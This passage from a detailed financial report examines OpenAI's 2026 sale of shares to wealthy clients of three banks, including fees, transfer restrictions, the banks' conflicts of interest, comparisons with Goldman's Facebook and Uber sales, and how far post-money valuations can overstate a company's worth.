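| Goldman, Anthropic | $200,000 ($25,000 management fee and $175,000 carry) | $25,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, Anthropic | $10,000 | $10,000 |
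| OpenAI with zero fees | Nothing | Nothing |

Carry strongly affects which investment does better. If OpenAI shares rose by 50% and the client paid no fees, Anthropic shares with 17.5% carry would have to rise by about 61% to produce the same profit, before counting the management fee.

### Why the banks charged so little

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company chose zero fees "to counter the high fee broker model". Large institutions handle the biggest trades in private shares, but much of the rest goes through small brokers, sometimes firms of one or two people, that find shares for buyers with a couple of hundred thousand dollars, according to Fortune's *Why the exploding secondaries market is hard to pin down* (2026).

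In April, the broker Gracia Group was offering at least $20 million of OpenAI shares through an SPV at a net price of $588.00 a share and a gross price of $605.64. The difference is exactly 3%, which is presumably the broker's charge. Buyers with less than $20 million would get a two-layer vehicle, and each layer can add its own fees.

But the same listing also shows the limits of OpenAI's argument. Even with the broker's 3% fee, the price was 12% below the $687.69 that the banks' clients had apparently paid a few weeks earlier. Buying through the broker would therefore have been cheaper, at least before any charges inside the SPV. Part of the discount may have reflected the risk that OpenAI would refuse to recognise the sale.

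A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI shares had become hard to sell and the banks had to make them cheaper. Parmar reported the waived carry in an article about falling demand for OpenAI's existing shares, some of which had no buyers, and contrasted it with Goldman's usual carry on Anthropic. The article does not claim that weak demand caused the waiver, but the contrast suggests it. If clients will give up 15% to 20% of their profits to invest in Anthropic, a bank that charges no carry on OpenAI may think the shares would otherwise be hard to sell.

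Prices at the time support this reading. Bids for existing Anthropic shares valued the company more than 50% above its last round, so Goldman's Anthropic clients could pay the carry and still expect a profit. Bids for OpenAI shares were about 10% below the price that clients paid in the March round.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation also gives some reason for caution. Its announcement of 31 March had not mentioned fees. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market* summarised an early version of Parmar's article, which had no comment from OpenAI. Bloomberg added the "zero fees" statement in an update about nine hours after first publishing the story. The explanation may still be true, but OpenAI was responding to bad press and had an interest in presenting low fees as generosity.

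Morgan Stanley's practice weakens the second explanation. A spokesperson for its wealth business told the Financial Times that it can "frequently offer access without management or carry fees". It charged no carry on Anthropic either, so the lack of carry on OpenAI is not evidence of how its clients saw the two companies. Only Goldman clearly departed from its usual terms. The sale also raised three times what OpenAI had wanted, which would be surprising if clients had been reluctant to buy, although the low fees must have helped.

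The banks may also have wanted to stay close to OpenAI, which was preparing for one of the largest IPOs in history, because banks that sell an IPO earn fees on it. If Goldman placed $1 billion of the shares and they doubled, a carry of 17.5% would have brought it $175 million. Goldman may have thought the relationship was worth giving that up.

Both explanations could be true, but the order of events would help show which matters more. OpenAI's account is largely right if it insisted on zero fees before the banks approached anyone, whereas weak demand is the better explanation if the banks dropped their fees after clients hesitated. The spokesperson's phrase "We did this" suggests that OpenAI set the terms, but its agreements with the banks are not public.

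### Transfer restrictions and unapproved sellers

OpenAI had other reasons to want a channel that it controlled. For years, people who could not buy shares from the company had been buying them from existing shareholders, often through several middlemen. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that nobody may transfer its shares, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without consent is void. The rule also covers pledges, so shareholders cannot use their shares as security for a loan unless OpenAI agrees.

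The word "indirectly" matters most to individual buyers. Suppose an early employee sells shares to an SPV without asking OpenAI, and the SPV's manager then sells interests in it to 40 investors. The investors may not realize that the restrictions affect them, because none of them has bought a share. If OpenAI treats the employee's sale as void, as it can, the SPV owns nothing and the investors have to try to recover their money from the manager or the employee.

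OpenAI named four types of deal to watch for:

- sales of its shares;
- interests in SPVs that own them;
- digital tokens that represent shares or a stake in such an SPV;
- "forward" contracts, in which a seller promises to hand over shares, or their value, at a later date.

OpenAI warned that a sale evading its restrictions would have "no economic value" for the buyer, and that either side might also have broken securities law. It acknowledged that some offers of its shares are legitimate, but published no list of approved sellers. It gave an email address for reporting firms that market access to its shares.

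OpenAI applied these rules in 2025, when the trading app Robinhood announced that it had created tokens of OpenAI shares. OpenAI replied that it had approved no transfer of equity. Robinhood later explained that an SPV held the shares and that the tokens were not technically equity, according to Axios' *You can buy OpenAI shares on Robinhood now* (2026). So buyers of the tokens owned no part of OpenAI, even if the tokens' value depended on its shares.

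OpenAI defended the bank placement and repeated its warning in the same statement. "People should be extremely cautious of any firm that purports to have access" to its shares, including through an SPV, the spokesperson told Bloomberg. The banks probably used SPVs too, but theirs would have had OpenAI's consent. An approved vehicle and an unapproved one can have the same legal form, the same type of manager and almost the same paperwork, so an investor may have no way to tell them apart except by asking OpenAI or trusting the bank's name.

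The approved channel's most obvious advantage for OpenAI was that the company received the money. The $3 billion from the banks' clients paid for new shares. When an employee or early investor sells existing shares, the buyer's money goes to the seller instead.

OpenAI also controlled the price. It sold to individuals at its own valuation of $852 billion. Buyers on the secondary market were bidding at a valuation of about $765 billion, according to Ken Smythe, founder of Next Round Capital, a marketplace for private shares. OpenAI had a clear interest in keeping individuals from buying on the secondary market, since a client who can buy freely at the lower valuation has little reason to pay more.

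The banks also found and checked the buyers, so OpenAI didn't have to. Friar told CNBC that OpenAI was trying out sales to individual investors, whom it also wanted to include in its IPO. The placement let it do this with a small number of rich people before any sale to the public.

A legal route also makes OpenAI's warnings about brokers easier to defend. Before March, OpenAI told individuals to stay away from brokers without offering them another way to buy shares. Afterwards it could point to the banks, but this helped only people rich enough to be their clients. Someone with $200,000 to invest, the typical customer of the small brokers Fortune describes, would not have met the usual requirements of these banks' wealth businesses.

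### The banks' other business with OpenAI

JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman were selling shares in a company that was also their borrower and a possible source of large fees.

JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs are among the 11 banks that provide OpenAI's revolving credit facility, which the company expanded to about $4.7 billion when the March round closed. OpenAI can borrow up to that limit, repay the money and borrow it again, though it had borrowed nothing at the time. The other lenders are Citi, Wells Fargo, Mizuho, Royal Bank of Canada, SMBC, UBS, HSBC and Santander. OpenAI has not published how much each bank committed, but an equal split would be about $427 million each.

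Goldman and Morgan Stanley were also helping OpenAI to prepare a confidential filing for its IPO, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported on 20 May, citing one unnamed person. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed, according to Forge Global. Banks that do this work usually become underwriters, which sell the new shares to investors for a fee, either by buying them from the company first or by agreeing to find buyers. OpenAI has postponed the listing, so neither bank has yet been able to earn that fee. It is unclear whether JPMorgan has a role in the IPO.

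Morgan Stanley staff invited Sam Altman to a meeting at their office in Menlo Park, California, months before ChatGPT came out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley’s OpenAI Ties Show How Bank Reels in Hot Startups* (2025). The bank became one of OpenAI's first customers and later won a lot of business from the company.

### Conflicts of interest and the usual safeguards

Clients who buy through a bank want a low price and frank advice, while OpenAI wanted to raise as much money as possible at a high price. A bank that hopes to run OpenAI's IPO has a reason to favour OpenAI, because the IPO mandate may be worth far more than any single client's fee. An adviser who told clients that the $852 billion valuation was too high would be working against the interests of colleagues in the investment bank.

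The credit facility also creates a smaller conflict of interest. If a company fails, lenders generally get their money back before shareholders do, so the clients' $3 billion made any future loan to OpenAI a little safer for the banks, at the clients' risk. This mattered little in March, when OpenAI had not borrowed from the facility and was raising $119 billion from other investors, but it would matter more if OpenAI ran short of cash and started borrowing from it.

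The IPO could create a conflict between a bank's clients, because those who already hold OpenAI shares want a high offer price and those buying in the IPO want a low one. The same bank may be advising both groups while it helps OpenAI set the price.

US banks deal with such conflicts in several ways. One is an information barrier, a set of rules that keeps confidential information about a company away from the staff who sell to clients. Bankers preparing an IPO may see accounts and forecasts that the public cannot, and a wealth adviser must not trade on them or pass them on. The barrier prevents insider dealing, but it does not help the client judge the investment. Part of the bank may know that a company is doing badly while an adviser in another part is selling its shares in good faith.

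Another safeguard is an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest. When a broker recommends an investment to an individual, however rich, the broker must act in that person's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets clients treat the advice with more caution, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The rule applies to recommendations, so a bank can largely avoid it by passing on an offer without recommending it.

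Morgan Stanley took this approach with Anthropic. It made no recommendation and did not act as a fiduciary, who must legally put the client's interests first. This is honest about the bank's position and partly explains the low fee. But clients must do the research alone, which is difficult when the company is private and publishes no full accounts, and even a net worth of $50 million does not give them access to OpenAI's books.

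Goldman took more responsibility and charged more for it. A spokesperson said that for investments in a single company, the bank usually acts as a fiduciary, researches the deal thoroughly and invests its own money alongside its clients. The bank then loses money if the shares fall, which gives it a reason to care about the price. This protects clients less if the bank stands to earn more from the company's IPO than it could lose on its own stake.

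It is unknown which approach the banks used for OpenAI or whether Goldman invested its own money. The fee waiver makes this more important, because Goldman justifies its normal fees partly by the research behind each deal. Clients who paid nothing would have had good reason to ask whether they were getting the same research. A bank that gives up carry, its share of clients' profits, also earns nothing more if the shares do well, so its main financial interest in the sale may be its relationship with OpenAI.

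The banks may soon face the same conflicts again. In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working with investment banks to raise money from wealthy and other individual investors in the autumn round, according to *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the hedge fund news site HedgeCo, adds that OpenAI planned to approach family offices, which manage the money of very rich families. Neither report names the banks or gives the fees.

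## How strong was the demand, and was the sale a record?

According to Babu, Sarah Friar told CNBC on 8 April 2026 that OpenAI had set out to raise $1 billion from individuals and raised more than $3 billion, and that this was the largest private placement the three banks had ever done. The amount is probably right, but the claim of a record is harder to check. In the same weeks, some large holders of existing OpenAI shares could not find buyers.

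### Where the claim comes from

Friar had made a similar claim when the March round closed. According to Wealth Professional, she called the sales the largest private placements the participating banks had executed. The article credits the remark to "The Times", apparently meaning the Financial Times. The plural suggests that each bank broke its own record. Babu's version uses the singular, which could mean only that the three banks together sold more than any of them had sold before. Neither article quotes Friar's exact words, so the reporters may have introduced the difference.

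OpenAI was more cautious in writing. In the passage of its announcement on individual investors, it reported the $3 billion and its first sale through banks, but did not mention a target or a record. Axios, which interviewed Friar the same day, reported no target either. The $1 billion figure seems to have become public only a week after the round closed, so outsiders cannot check whether it was the original goal.

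None of the three banks appears to have publicly confirmed the amount or the record. Parmar notes that banks declined to comment for the Bloomberg article of 1 April. Their silence is weak evidence against Friar's account, because a bank that hopes to run a company's IPO has good reason to say little about the company. But banks do sometimes confirm such deals. When Goldman's wealth clients lent money to the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015, a Goldman spokeswoman gave the amount and described the deal as one of the largest of its kind.

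Friar had an interest in making demand sound strong. OpenAI expected to go public within months, and in the same interview she promised to reserve some of the IPO shares for individuals. The $3 billion figure is still credible, since three banks knew the true amount and a finance chief who misstated it could face a fraud case. Her "largest ever" claim is less precise, and she would have had to rely on the banks for it.

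*OpenAI plans retail IPO shares as demand surges*, a small news site's retelling of the CNBC interview, reports that Friar said one bank's system broke after the bank opened the data room, an online store of confidential documents for possible investors. No other source includes this detail. If it is accurate, clients could read at least some of OpenAI's papers before they bought, and many people logged in at once. But looking at the documents was free, and the bank may have built the system for a few hundred users.

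Friar also told Bloomberg that the whole $122 billion round was far bigger than any IPO in history, according to Capital Brief. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised 90% of that money, so the round's size is almost no evidence of demand from individuals.

### More orders than shares, or more shares than planned

A sale is oversubscribed when investors ask for more than the seller is offering. The seller can then give each of them less, raise the price or enlarge the offer. In August 2025, OpenAI gave investors less than they asked for when it raised $8.3 billion from institutions at a valuation of $300 billion. The New York Times reported that this sale was five times oversubscribed, which implies orders of roughly $40 billion. Fortune (2025) added that many early investors were frustrated by how little they got.

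OpenAI enlarged the offer in the bank placement. The public figures show that it accepted orders for more than $3 billion, but not how much clients asked to buy. Friar's statement is equally consistent with weak and strong demand beyond that amount. If clients asked for $3.1 billion, OpenAI accepted nearly all of it and the banks had few willing buyers left at that price. If they asked for $9 billion, two thirds of the demand went unmet.

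Morningstar reports that Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst, saw the sale as a response to "enormous investor appetite for top startups and very limited supply". She was describing the market for leading start-ups in general and gave no figure for orders of OpenAI shares.

An enlarged offer is in one way better evidence of demand than a large order book, because the investors have committed the money, whereas orders can be inflated. A client who wants $2 million of shares and expects to get half of what they request may ask for $4 million. If every client does this, a sale with just enough real demand will receive orders for twice the shares available.

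But the size of an offer also depends on how much money the seller wants. When Goldman sold Facebook shares in January 2011, it had received more than $3 billion of requests by 5 January, according to Fortune, and had decided to turn away clients who wanted to invest only the $2 million minimum. Twelve days later, SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Gets $7 Billion in Facebook Share Orders, Blocks U.S Investors* (2011) put the orders at $7 billion. Facebook could accept anything from $375 million to $1.5 billion and took $1 billion. It said it had "no immediate plans" for the money.

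OpenAI was unprofitable and had committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, so it had much less reason than Facebook to refuse money. Its decision to accept three times its target reflects its need for cash as well as investors' enthusiasm. Facebook's sale was a third of the size, but there is better evidence that its buyers wanted more shares than they could get.

Comparing the amount raised with the target can also mislead. OpenAI chose the $1 billion target, and a company selling to individuals through banks for the first time might well set a low one. If the target had been $3 billion, nobody would have described the same $3 billion in purchases as three times what OpenAI expected.

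The sale also did not need many buyers. A Goldman client with an average-sized account who put 2% of it into OpenAI would have invested $1.4 million. About 700 such clients could have bought $1 billion of shares, and a little over 2,100 could have bought the whole $3 billion placement. The actual number of buyers is unknown, but the three banks are among the world's largest wealth managers and could have raised $3 billion even if most of their clients had no interest in the shares.

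### A weak market for existing shares

On 1 April, the day after the March round closed, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI shares were becoming very hard to sell on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares. Ken Smythe of Next Round Capital told Bloomberg that about six institutions, including hedge funds and venture capital firms with large stakes, had approached his company in recent weeks to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares. Smythe said such shares would have sold within days a year earlier, but this time he could not find a buyer among hundreds of institutional investors.

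Yet Next Round was also receiving bids at a valuation of about $765 billion, or about $617 a share, 10% less than the banks' clients presumably paid. Both of Smythe's statements can be true if the sellers wanted more than the bidders would pay. The Deep Dive's retelling, *Anthropic Shares Surge in Demand as OpenAI Struggles on Secondary Market*, reports no interest even at $765 billion, but this seems to be a misreading, because Parmar gives that figure as the valuation at which buyers were bidding.

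Buyers were much keener on Anthropic, and had told Next Round that they had $2 billion of cash ready for Anthropic shares. Hiive, another marketplace, had recorded more than $1.6 billion of demand for them, according to The Deep Dive. Bids on Next Round and a third platform, Augment, valued Anthropic at about $600 billion, 58% above the $380 billion of its latest funding round.

Adam Crawley, a co-founder of Augment, attributed the difference to how much room each company had to grow. He told Parmar that buyers were betting Anthropic's valuation would catch up with OpenAI's, while the near-term return on OpenAI shares was less clear. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at a $600 billion valuation would gain 42% if the company reached OpenAI's $852 billion, ignoring any new shares it issued. OpenAI buyers could not make the same bet, because there was no larger AI start-up for OpenAI to catch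 up with. Crawley also thought that Anthropic was growing faster because it had won more business customers, and some investors were worried about OpenAI's spending on infrastructure.

### How far to trust the trading platforms

The Bloomberg report relied on a few private marketplaces. Its two most striking figures for OpenAI, the $600 million of shares without a buyer and the bids valuing the company at $765 billion, came only from Smythe, at one of those marketplaces. Crawley agreed that demand was stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and Hiive's figure covers only Anthropic.

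Next Round was also small for a sale of this size. According to Parmar, the firm had handled about $2.5 billion of transactions in total, and the OpenAI shares on offer equalled almost a quarter of that. A larger broker might have found buyers that Next Round could not reach. The $600 million on offer was only about 0.07% of OpenAI at the March valuation, so it shows that six owners had trouble selling, but not that most owners wanted to sell.

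Marketplaces earn money when shares change hands, so they have a reason to publicise whatever is selling. Talk of unlimited interest in Anthropic may encourage its shareholders to sell and hesitant buyers to hurry. The $2 billion is also a weak measure of demand, because buyers had only "indicated" that they had the cash ready, and how much they would have spent at a particular price is unknown.

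Other evidence still supports the general picture. *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in September that demand for OpenAI shares had recovered somewhat from lows earlier in the year. The source was Javier Avalos, chief executive of Caplight, a private-markets platform not mentioned in Parmar's article. Avalos also had an interest in an active market, but his account independently confirms that demand was weak in the spring.

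Gracia Group's April listing is also consistent with a discount. Its price, including the broker's charge, implies a valuation of about $750 billion, slightly below Smythe's bids. This was an asking price, not a completed trade, but a seller who could get the round's price would have little reason to advertise shares for 12% less. OpenAI shares therefore probably traded at a discount in early April, though the size of the discount is uncertain and the claim that they were almost unsellable rests mainly on Smythe's account.

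### Why new shares sold while old ones did not

Bank clients spent $3 billion on shares at the full price, while institutions would not spend $600 million on cheaper ones. At Next Round's bid prices, the clients' new shares were worth only about $2.7 billion. Several differences between the two markets help to explain the contrast.

Buyers' reactions depend partly on who is selling. They know that a company issuing new shares wants the money to grow, but when a hedge fund sells a large stake just before an expected IPO, they wonder what it knows. The reason can be harmless, since Parmar points out that existing investors often buy in a new round because refusing might annoy the founders, then sell some of their holding on the secondary market. Even a successful large round can therefore increase the supply of existing shares for sale. The caption to a video interview with Smythe, published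 with the article, describes OpenAI shares as "flooding the market".

The round also took buyers away from Next Round's sellers, who were trying to sell another $600 million of shares to similar investors in the same weeks. Until 31 March, institutions might be able to buy OpenAI shares from the company itself, with its consent and with whatever rights came with new shares. About 25 institutions did so, and paid up to $9 billion.

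The banks' clients paid no carry, a fee taken as a share of the profit. This made the banks' offer more attractive, but it does not fully explain why anyone would choose the higher price. Suppose two investors each put $1 million into OpenAI, one at the round's price without fees and the other at a 10% discount through a vehicle that takes 20% of the profit.

| Change from the round's price | Bank client's profit | Secondary buyer's profit after carry |
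|---|---|---|
| Rises 50% | $500,000 | $533,000 |
| Rises 80% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Doubles | $1,000,000 | $978,000 |

The bank client does better than a buyer of the discounted shares only if the shares rise by more than 80%. If the carry were lower, they would have to rise further. Someone expecting a moderate gain should therefore have preferred the discounted shares, unless those shares came with further charges or had another problem.

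Legal risk was an obvious drawback. OpenAI repeated on 1 April that unapproved transfers could leave buyers with an invalid interest, according to Oninvest. If the shares are otherwise worth the round's price, a 10% discount exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing everything for a buyer who doesn't mind risk. Most people do mind, so even a smaller chance could explain the whole discount. The lower price would then reflect doubts about whether transfers were valid rather than doubts about OpenAI.

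Legal risk may explain why a bank client would pay more than a secondary buyer for OpenAI shares, but it cannot explain why the secondary market valued OpenAI and Anthropic so differently. Anthropic also forbids transfers without its permission, as Parmar notes, yet buyers were offering a premium of more than 50% for its shares. The difference must mostly reflect what buyers expected the two companies to earn.

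The buyers were also different. Next Round deals with institutions that can compare many private companies and move money to whichever looks cheapest, while a rich individual usually sees only a few offers, chosen by a bank. Gracia Group's main offer started at $20 million, so many of the banks' clients could not have bought the discounted shares on those terms. Others may not have known about the secondary price or may have trusted a familiar bank more than an unknown broker.

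The Financial Times warned that individuals tend to be less sophisticated than venture capital firms and usually invest later, at higher valuations, according to Wealth Professional. If so, the bank placement may show that OpenAI had found buyers who were less sensitive to price. It turned to rich individuals again in the autumn, when it had raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026). But established fund managers also appear to have paid the full price in March, so individuals were not the only investors willing to pay it.

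Timing may have played a part. OpenAI had fixed its valuation by 27 February, while Smythe was describing the few weeks before 1 April. Some clients may have committed before the secondary market weakened. The dates of the banks' offers would help to check this, but the banks have not published them.

### Goldman's sale of Facebook shares

The best-known earlier sale of this kind is Goldman's $1 billion Facebook offering, which valued the company at about $50 billion. A month earlier, Goldman, its funds and the Russian investment firm Digital Sky Technologies had invested another $500 million. Clients had to have at least $10 million and invest at least $2 million, according to *Is Goldman forgetting someone on Facebook deal?* (Primack, 2011).

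*US clients excluded from Facebook offering* (2011) reports that Goldman had planned to sell as much as $1.5 billion before it excluded its US clients. The sale therefore raised its $1 billion from non-US clients only. With US clients included and $7 billion in orders, Goldman could probably have sold much more if Facebook had wanted the money.

Franklin Allen, a finance professor at Wharton, said the Facebook deal was "not exactly the same" as an ordinary private placement because Goldman used a fund and invested its own money, according to Knowledge at Wharton. OpenAI's buyers probably also invested through vehicles, so the use of a fund is no reason to leave Facebook out of the comparison.

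Facebook went public in May 2012 at $38 a share, which valued the company at about $104 billion, roughly double its valuation when Goldman's clients invested. Their gain per share was smaller because Facebook had issued more shares, and they could not yet take the profit because they had agreed to hold until at least 2013. Anyone who stayed invested did far better. Everything PR News' *Goldman's 2011 Facebook Valuation* puts the company's later value at $1.5 trillion, 30 times the valuation when Goldman's clients invested.

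### Three banks and Uber

In January 2015 Goldman raised $1.6 billion for Uber from its wealth clients, as its spokeswoman confirmed in *Uber raises $1.6 billion in financing from Goldman Sachs* (2015). The clients bought convertible bonds, which pay interest and can be converted into shares. According to unnamed sources in the trade magazine Financial Advisor, the bonds ran for six years and would convert at 20% to 30% below Uber's IPO valuation. The interest rate would rise over time if Uber did not go public within four years. Goldman had set out to sell "more than $1 billion", so it probably enlarged this offer too, though by much less than OpenAI did.

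A year later, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America's Merrill Lynch offered their clients Uber shares at $48.77 each, as part of a $2.1 billion round led by T. Rowe Price and Tiger Global, according to Fortune (2016). Morgan Stanley used a fund called New Riders. It offered $475 million of shares to clients with at least $10 million, who could invest between $250,000 and 5% of their net worth, according to LittleSis, a database of business and political ties. Neither bank seems to have disclosed how much it sold.

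The 290-page New Riders document left out Uber's net income and official annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg report in Financial Advisor. Large institutions investing in Uber did receive such figures. Morgan Stanley warned clients that it had done only "limited due diligence" on Uber, Fortune (2016) reports. JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank declined to sell Uber shares because the company would not provide financial details, according to Business Insider's *Uber's bankers wouldn't give private investors revenue or income*.

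JPMorgan did sell OpenAI shares ten years later. It may have obtained better information from OpenAI, which would fit the story about the data room, or it may have relaxed its standards. Buyers in the Uber sale were willing to invest without knowing the company's revenue, so investment by rich clients is not necessarily an informed judgement of a company's value.

Uber listed in May 2019 at $45 a share. Morgan Stanley's clients had paid $48.77 more than three years earlier, so they were down about 8% at the IPO price. The shares closed at $41.57 on the first day, 15% below what the clients had paid. A minimum investment of $250,000 was then worth about $213,000, and the bank could also have charged up to $5,000 in fees. The fund could not sell for another 180 days, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley wealth management clients burned in Uber IPO* (2019). Morgan Stanley earned millions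 of dollars for leading the IPO.

Goldman's clients had invested in the same company and made money. If their bonds converted on the reported terms, each $1 million became shares worth between $1.25 million and $1.43 million at the IPO price, on top of the interest. At the first day's closing price, they would still have gained at least 15%. Their conversion price depended on the IPO price, so a disappointing listing lowered the cost of their shares. Morgan Stanley's clients had no such protection, and none has been reported for OpenAI's buyers.

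| Sale | Raised from clients | Company valuation | Main terms | Clients' result at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Goldman, 2011 | $1 billion | $50 billion | $2 million minimum; 4% fee and 5% of profit; no US clients | Roughly doubled, before fees |
| Uber, Goldman, 2015 | $1.6 billion | $40 billion in the previous round | Bonds converting at 20–30% below the IPO valuation | Gain of 25–43%, plus interest |
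| Uber, Morgan Stanley, 2016 | Unknown ($475 million offered) | $62.5 billion | $250,000 minimum; fee of up to 2% | Loss of about 8%, before fees |
| Uber, Bank of America, 2016 | Unknown | $62.5 billion | Minimum reportedly $1 million | Loss of about 8%, before fees |
| OpenAI, three banks, 2026 | Over $3 billion | $852 billion | No carry; most other terms unpublished | No IPO yet |

### What "largest" could mean

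If Friar meant the three banks' combined sale, her claim holds against all these precedents. OpenAI raised almost twice as much as Uber did from Goldman's clients in 2015, and three times as much as Facebook did in 2011. OpenAI's sale is still larger after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between early 2015 and early 2026, so the Uber sale would be worth about $2.2 billion in 2026 money. Morgan Stanley and Bank of America cannot have sold more than $2.1 billion of Uber shares between them in 2016, because that was the size of the whole round.

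But this compares a sale by three banks with a sale by one. Wealth Professional makes a stronger and much less certain claim, that these were the largest placements each bank had done. If the banks split the sale equally, each would have sold slightly more than $1 billion. That is far more than the $475 million Morgan Stanley offered in Uber and slightly more than Goldman's Facebook sale, but well below the $1.6 billion Goldman raised for Uber.

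To set its own record, Goldman would have had to sell more than $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares. If the total was close to $3 billion, that would be over half, leaving at most about $1.4 billion for JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley together. This is possible, but nobody has reported such a split. Friar may also have been counting only share sales, which would exclude the Uber deal because it was in bonds. Goldman would then have needed to beat only the $1 billion it raised for Facebook. No comparable earlier sale by JPMorgan has been found, so whether it set a record cannot be checked.

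Taken literally, "private placement" covers far more than sales to rich clients. Companies also place bonds privately, often with institutions. Uber sold $2 billion of bonds this way in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Raised $2 Billion With a Secretive Selling Technique* (2018). That deal was smaller than OpenAI's, but these three banks handle many private deals, some of which never become public. Nobody outside the banks could confirm that $3 billion exceeds them all, and Friar probably didn't mean the claim that broadly.

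The OpenAI placement was small as a share of the company. The banks' clients bought about 0.35% of OpenAI, whereas Goldman's clients bought about 2% of Facebook in 2011. The banks' clients would have had to invest $17 billion to buy 2% of OpenAI.

The claim is therefore most likely to be true if "largest" means the most money these banks' wealth clients had together invested in one private company in a single sale. Even that could be wrong if a bigger sale took place after 2016. The most likely candidate is Anthropic's February 2026 round, for which Morgan Stanley and Goldman also sought money from their clients. The amount those clients invested does not appear to be public.

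## What did the buyers own, and what has it been worth since?

A bank client who put $1 million into OpenAI in March 2026 had a stake worth up to about $1.47 million at the price new investors paid in November. The gain is only on paper, because OpenAI has not gone public and its shareholders need its consent to sell. Neither OpenAI nor the banks have published the rights that came with the stake.

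### What late-stage investors usually get

Large investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, whose main advantage over common shares is a liquidation preference. If the company closes down or another company buys it, preferred shareholders can take back what they invested before common shareholders receive anything. If it would pay more, they can instead convert their shares into common shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds.

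Suppose a bank client has this right and a buyer pays $500 billion for OpenAI. Shares that cost $1 million at the $852 billion valuation would be worth about $587,000 as common shares, so the client would take $1 million under the preference instead. If the buyer paid $1.25 trillion, the client would convert to common shares, which would be worth more than $1 million.

The preference would probably help less in a bankruptcy, because lenders and suppliers have to be paid before any shareholder. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments in July. PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion. Most of this is payment for future services, and suppliers could resell some of the capacity, so OpenAI would not owe the full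 amount if it failed. But even a small part of it could leave nothing for shareholders.

The preference also gives no protection against a disappointing IPO. Preferred shares normally convert into common shares when a company lists, as SoftBank's OpenAI shares will, and the preference then disappears. Some investors negotiate a separate guarantee. The payments company Square sold shares for $15.46 each in 2014 and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. It listed at $9 a year later and had to give them extra shares, which diluted its other shareholders' stakes. No such guarantee has been reported for OpenAI's bank clients.

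Preferred shares often come with some protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price. If OpenAI sold new shares below March's price, each older preferred share might convert into slightly more than one common share. The usual formula makes up for only part of the loss, and it doesn't apply when the company issues shares at a higher price.

Voting rights give the banks' clients little influence over OpenAI. Together they own about 0.35% of the company, and if they invested through a vehicle, its manager probably votes on their behalf. In any case, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appoints OpenAI's directors. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits.

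Information rights could matter more. Private companies often promise regular financial accounts to investors above a certain size, and a bank's vehicle holding $1 billion of shares might qualify. The contract would determine whether the manager could share those accounts with clients. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, relays a Financial Times report that much larger investors were frustrated in the autumn by how opaque OpenAI's finances were.

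The clients may not have received preferred shares. If they paid the anchor investors' price for a class with fewer rights, they got a worse deal than the anchors.

### Why a post-money valuation can be too high

A post-money valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. This treats every share as equally valuable, even though employees' common shares lack the protections that the newest shares may have.

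A hypothetical company has 100 million shares, including 10 million new preferred shares that investors have just bought for $10 each, giving it a post-money valuation of $1 billion. In a year it will either go public at a valuation of $1 billion or be sold for $400 million, and the two outcomes are equally likely. In an IPO, the new investors' 10% is worth $100 million. In a sale, they use their preference to get their $100 million back. Ignoring interest, $10 a share was therefore a fair price.

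But the company is worth only $700 million, the average of the two outcomes, so the post-money valuation is 43% too high. The other 90 million shares will be worth $900 million after an IPO or $300 million after a sale. The average is $600 million, or $6.67 a share, a third less than the new investors paid.

The standard study of this problem is *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, which the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev published in 2020. They took the terms of each class of share from the legal filings of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They modelled many possible futures for each company, ending in an IPO, a sale or a failure, and calculated what each class would receive under its contract. They used these payouts to work out the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors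 had paid for them.

Reported valuations averaged 48% above the calculated values, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double them. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. At the calculated values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Companies that gave new investors the most generous terms, such as guaranteed returns in an IPO or the right to be paid before all other shareholders, tended to have the most inflated valuations.

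The result depends on the assumed probability of a bad outcome. If the hypothetical company had a 90% chance of an IPO, it would be worth $940 million and its post-money valuation would be only 6% too high. Investors who expect a company to list soon can therefore reasonably treat its preferred and common shares as almost equal in value. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, so it can't be used to test whether they were too optimistic.

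Nobody can apply the 48% average to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation without knowing the terms of its shares. The criticism's implications for the banks' clients depend on which class of shares they bought. If they received the same preferred shares as the anchor investors, they did not necessarily overpay, even if OpenAI as a whole was worth less than $852 billion. If they received common shares, they paid for protections they did not get.

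### The price from April to September

Institutions were bidding for existing OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $765 billion around the time the March round closed. By late April, the price on Forge Global's marketplace implied a valuation of about $880 billion, slightly above the round's. The two figures come from different platforms, which have different customers and may calculate valuations differently, so the 15% difference does not necessarily mean the price rose that much in a month.

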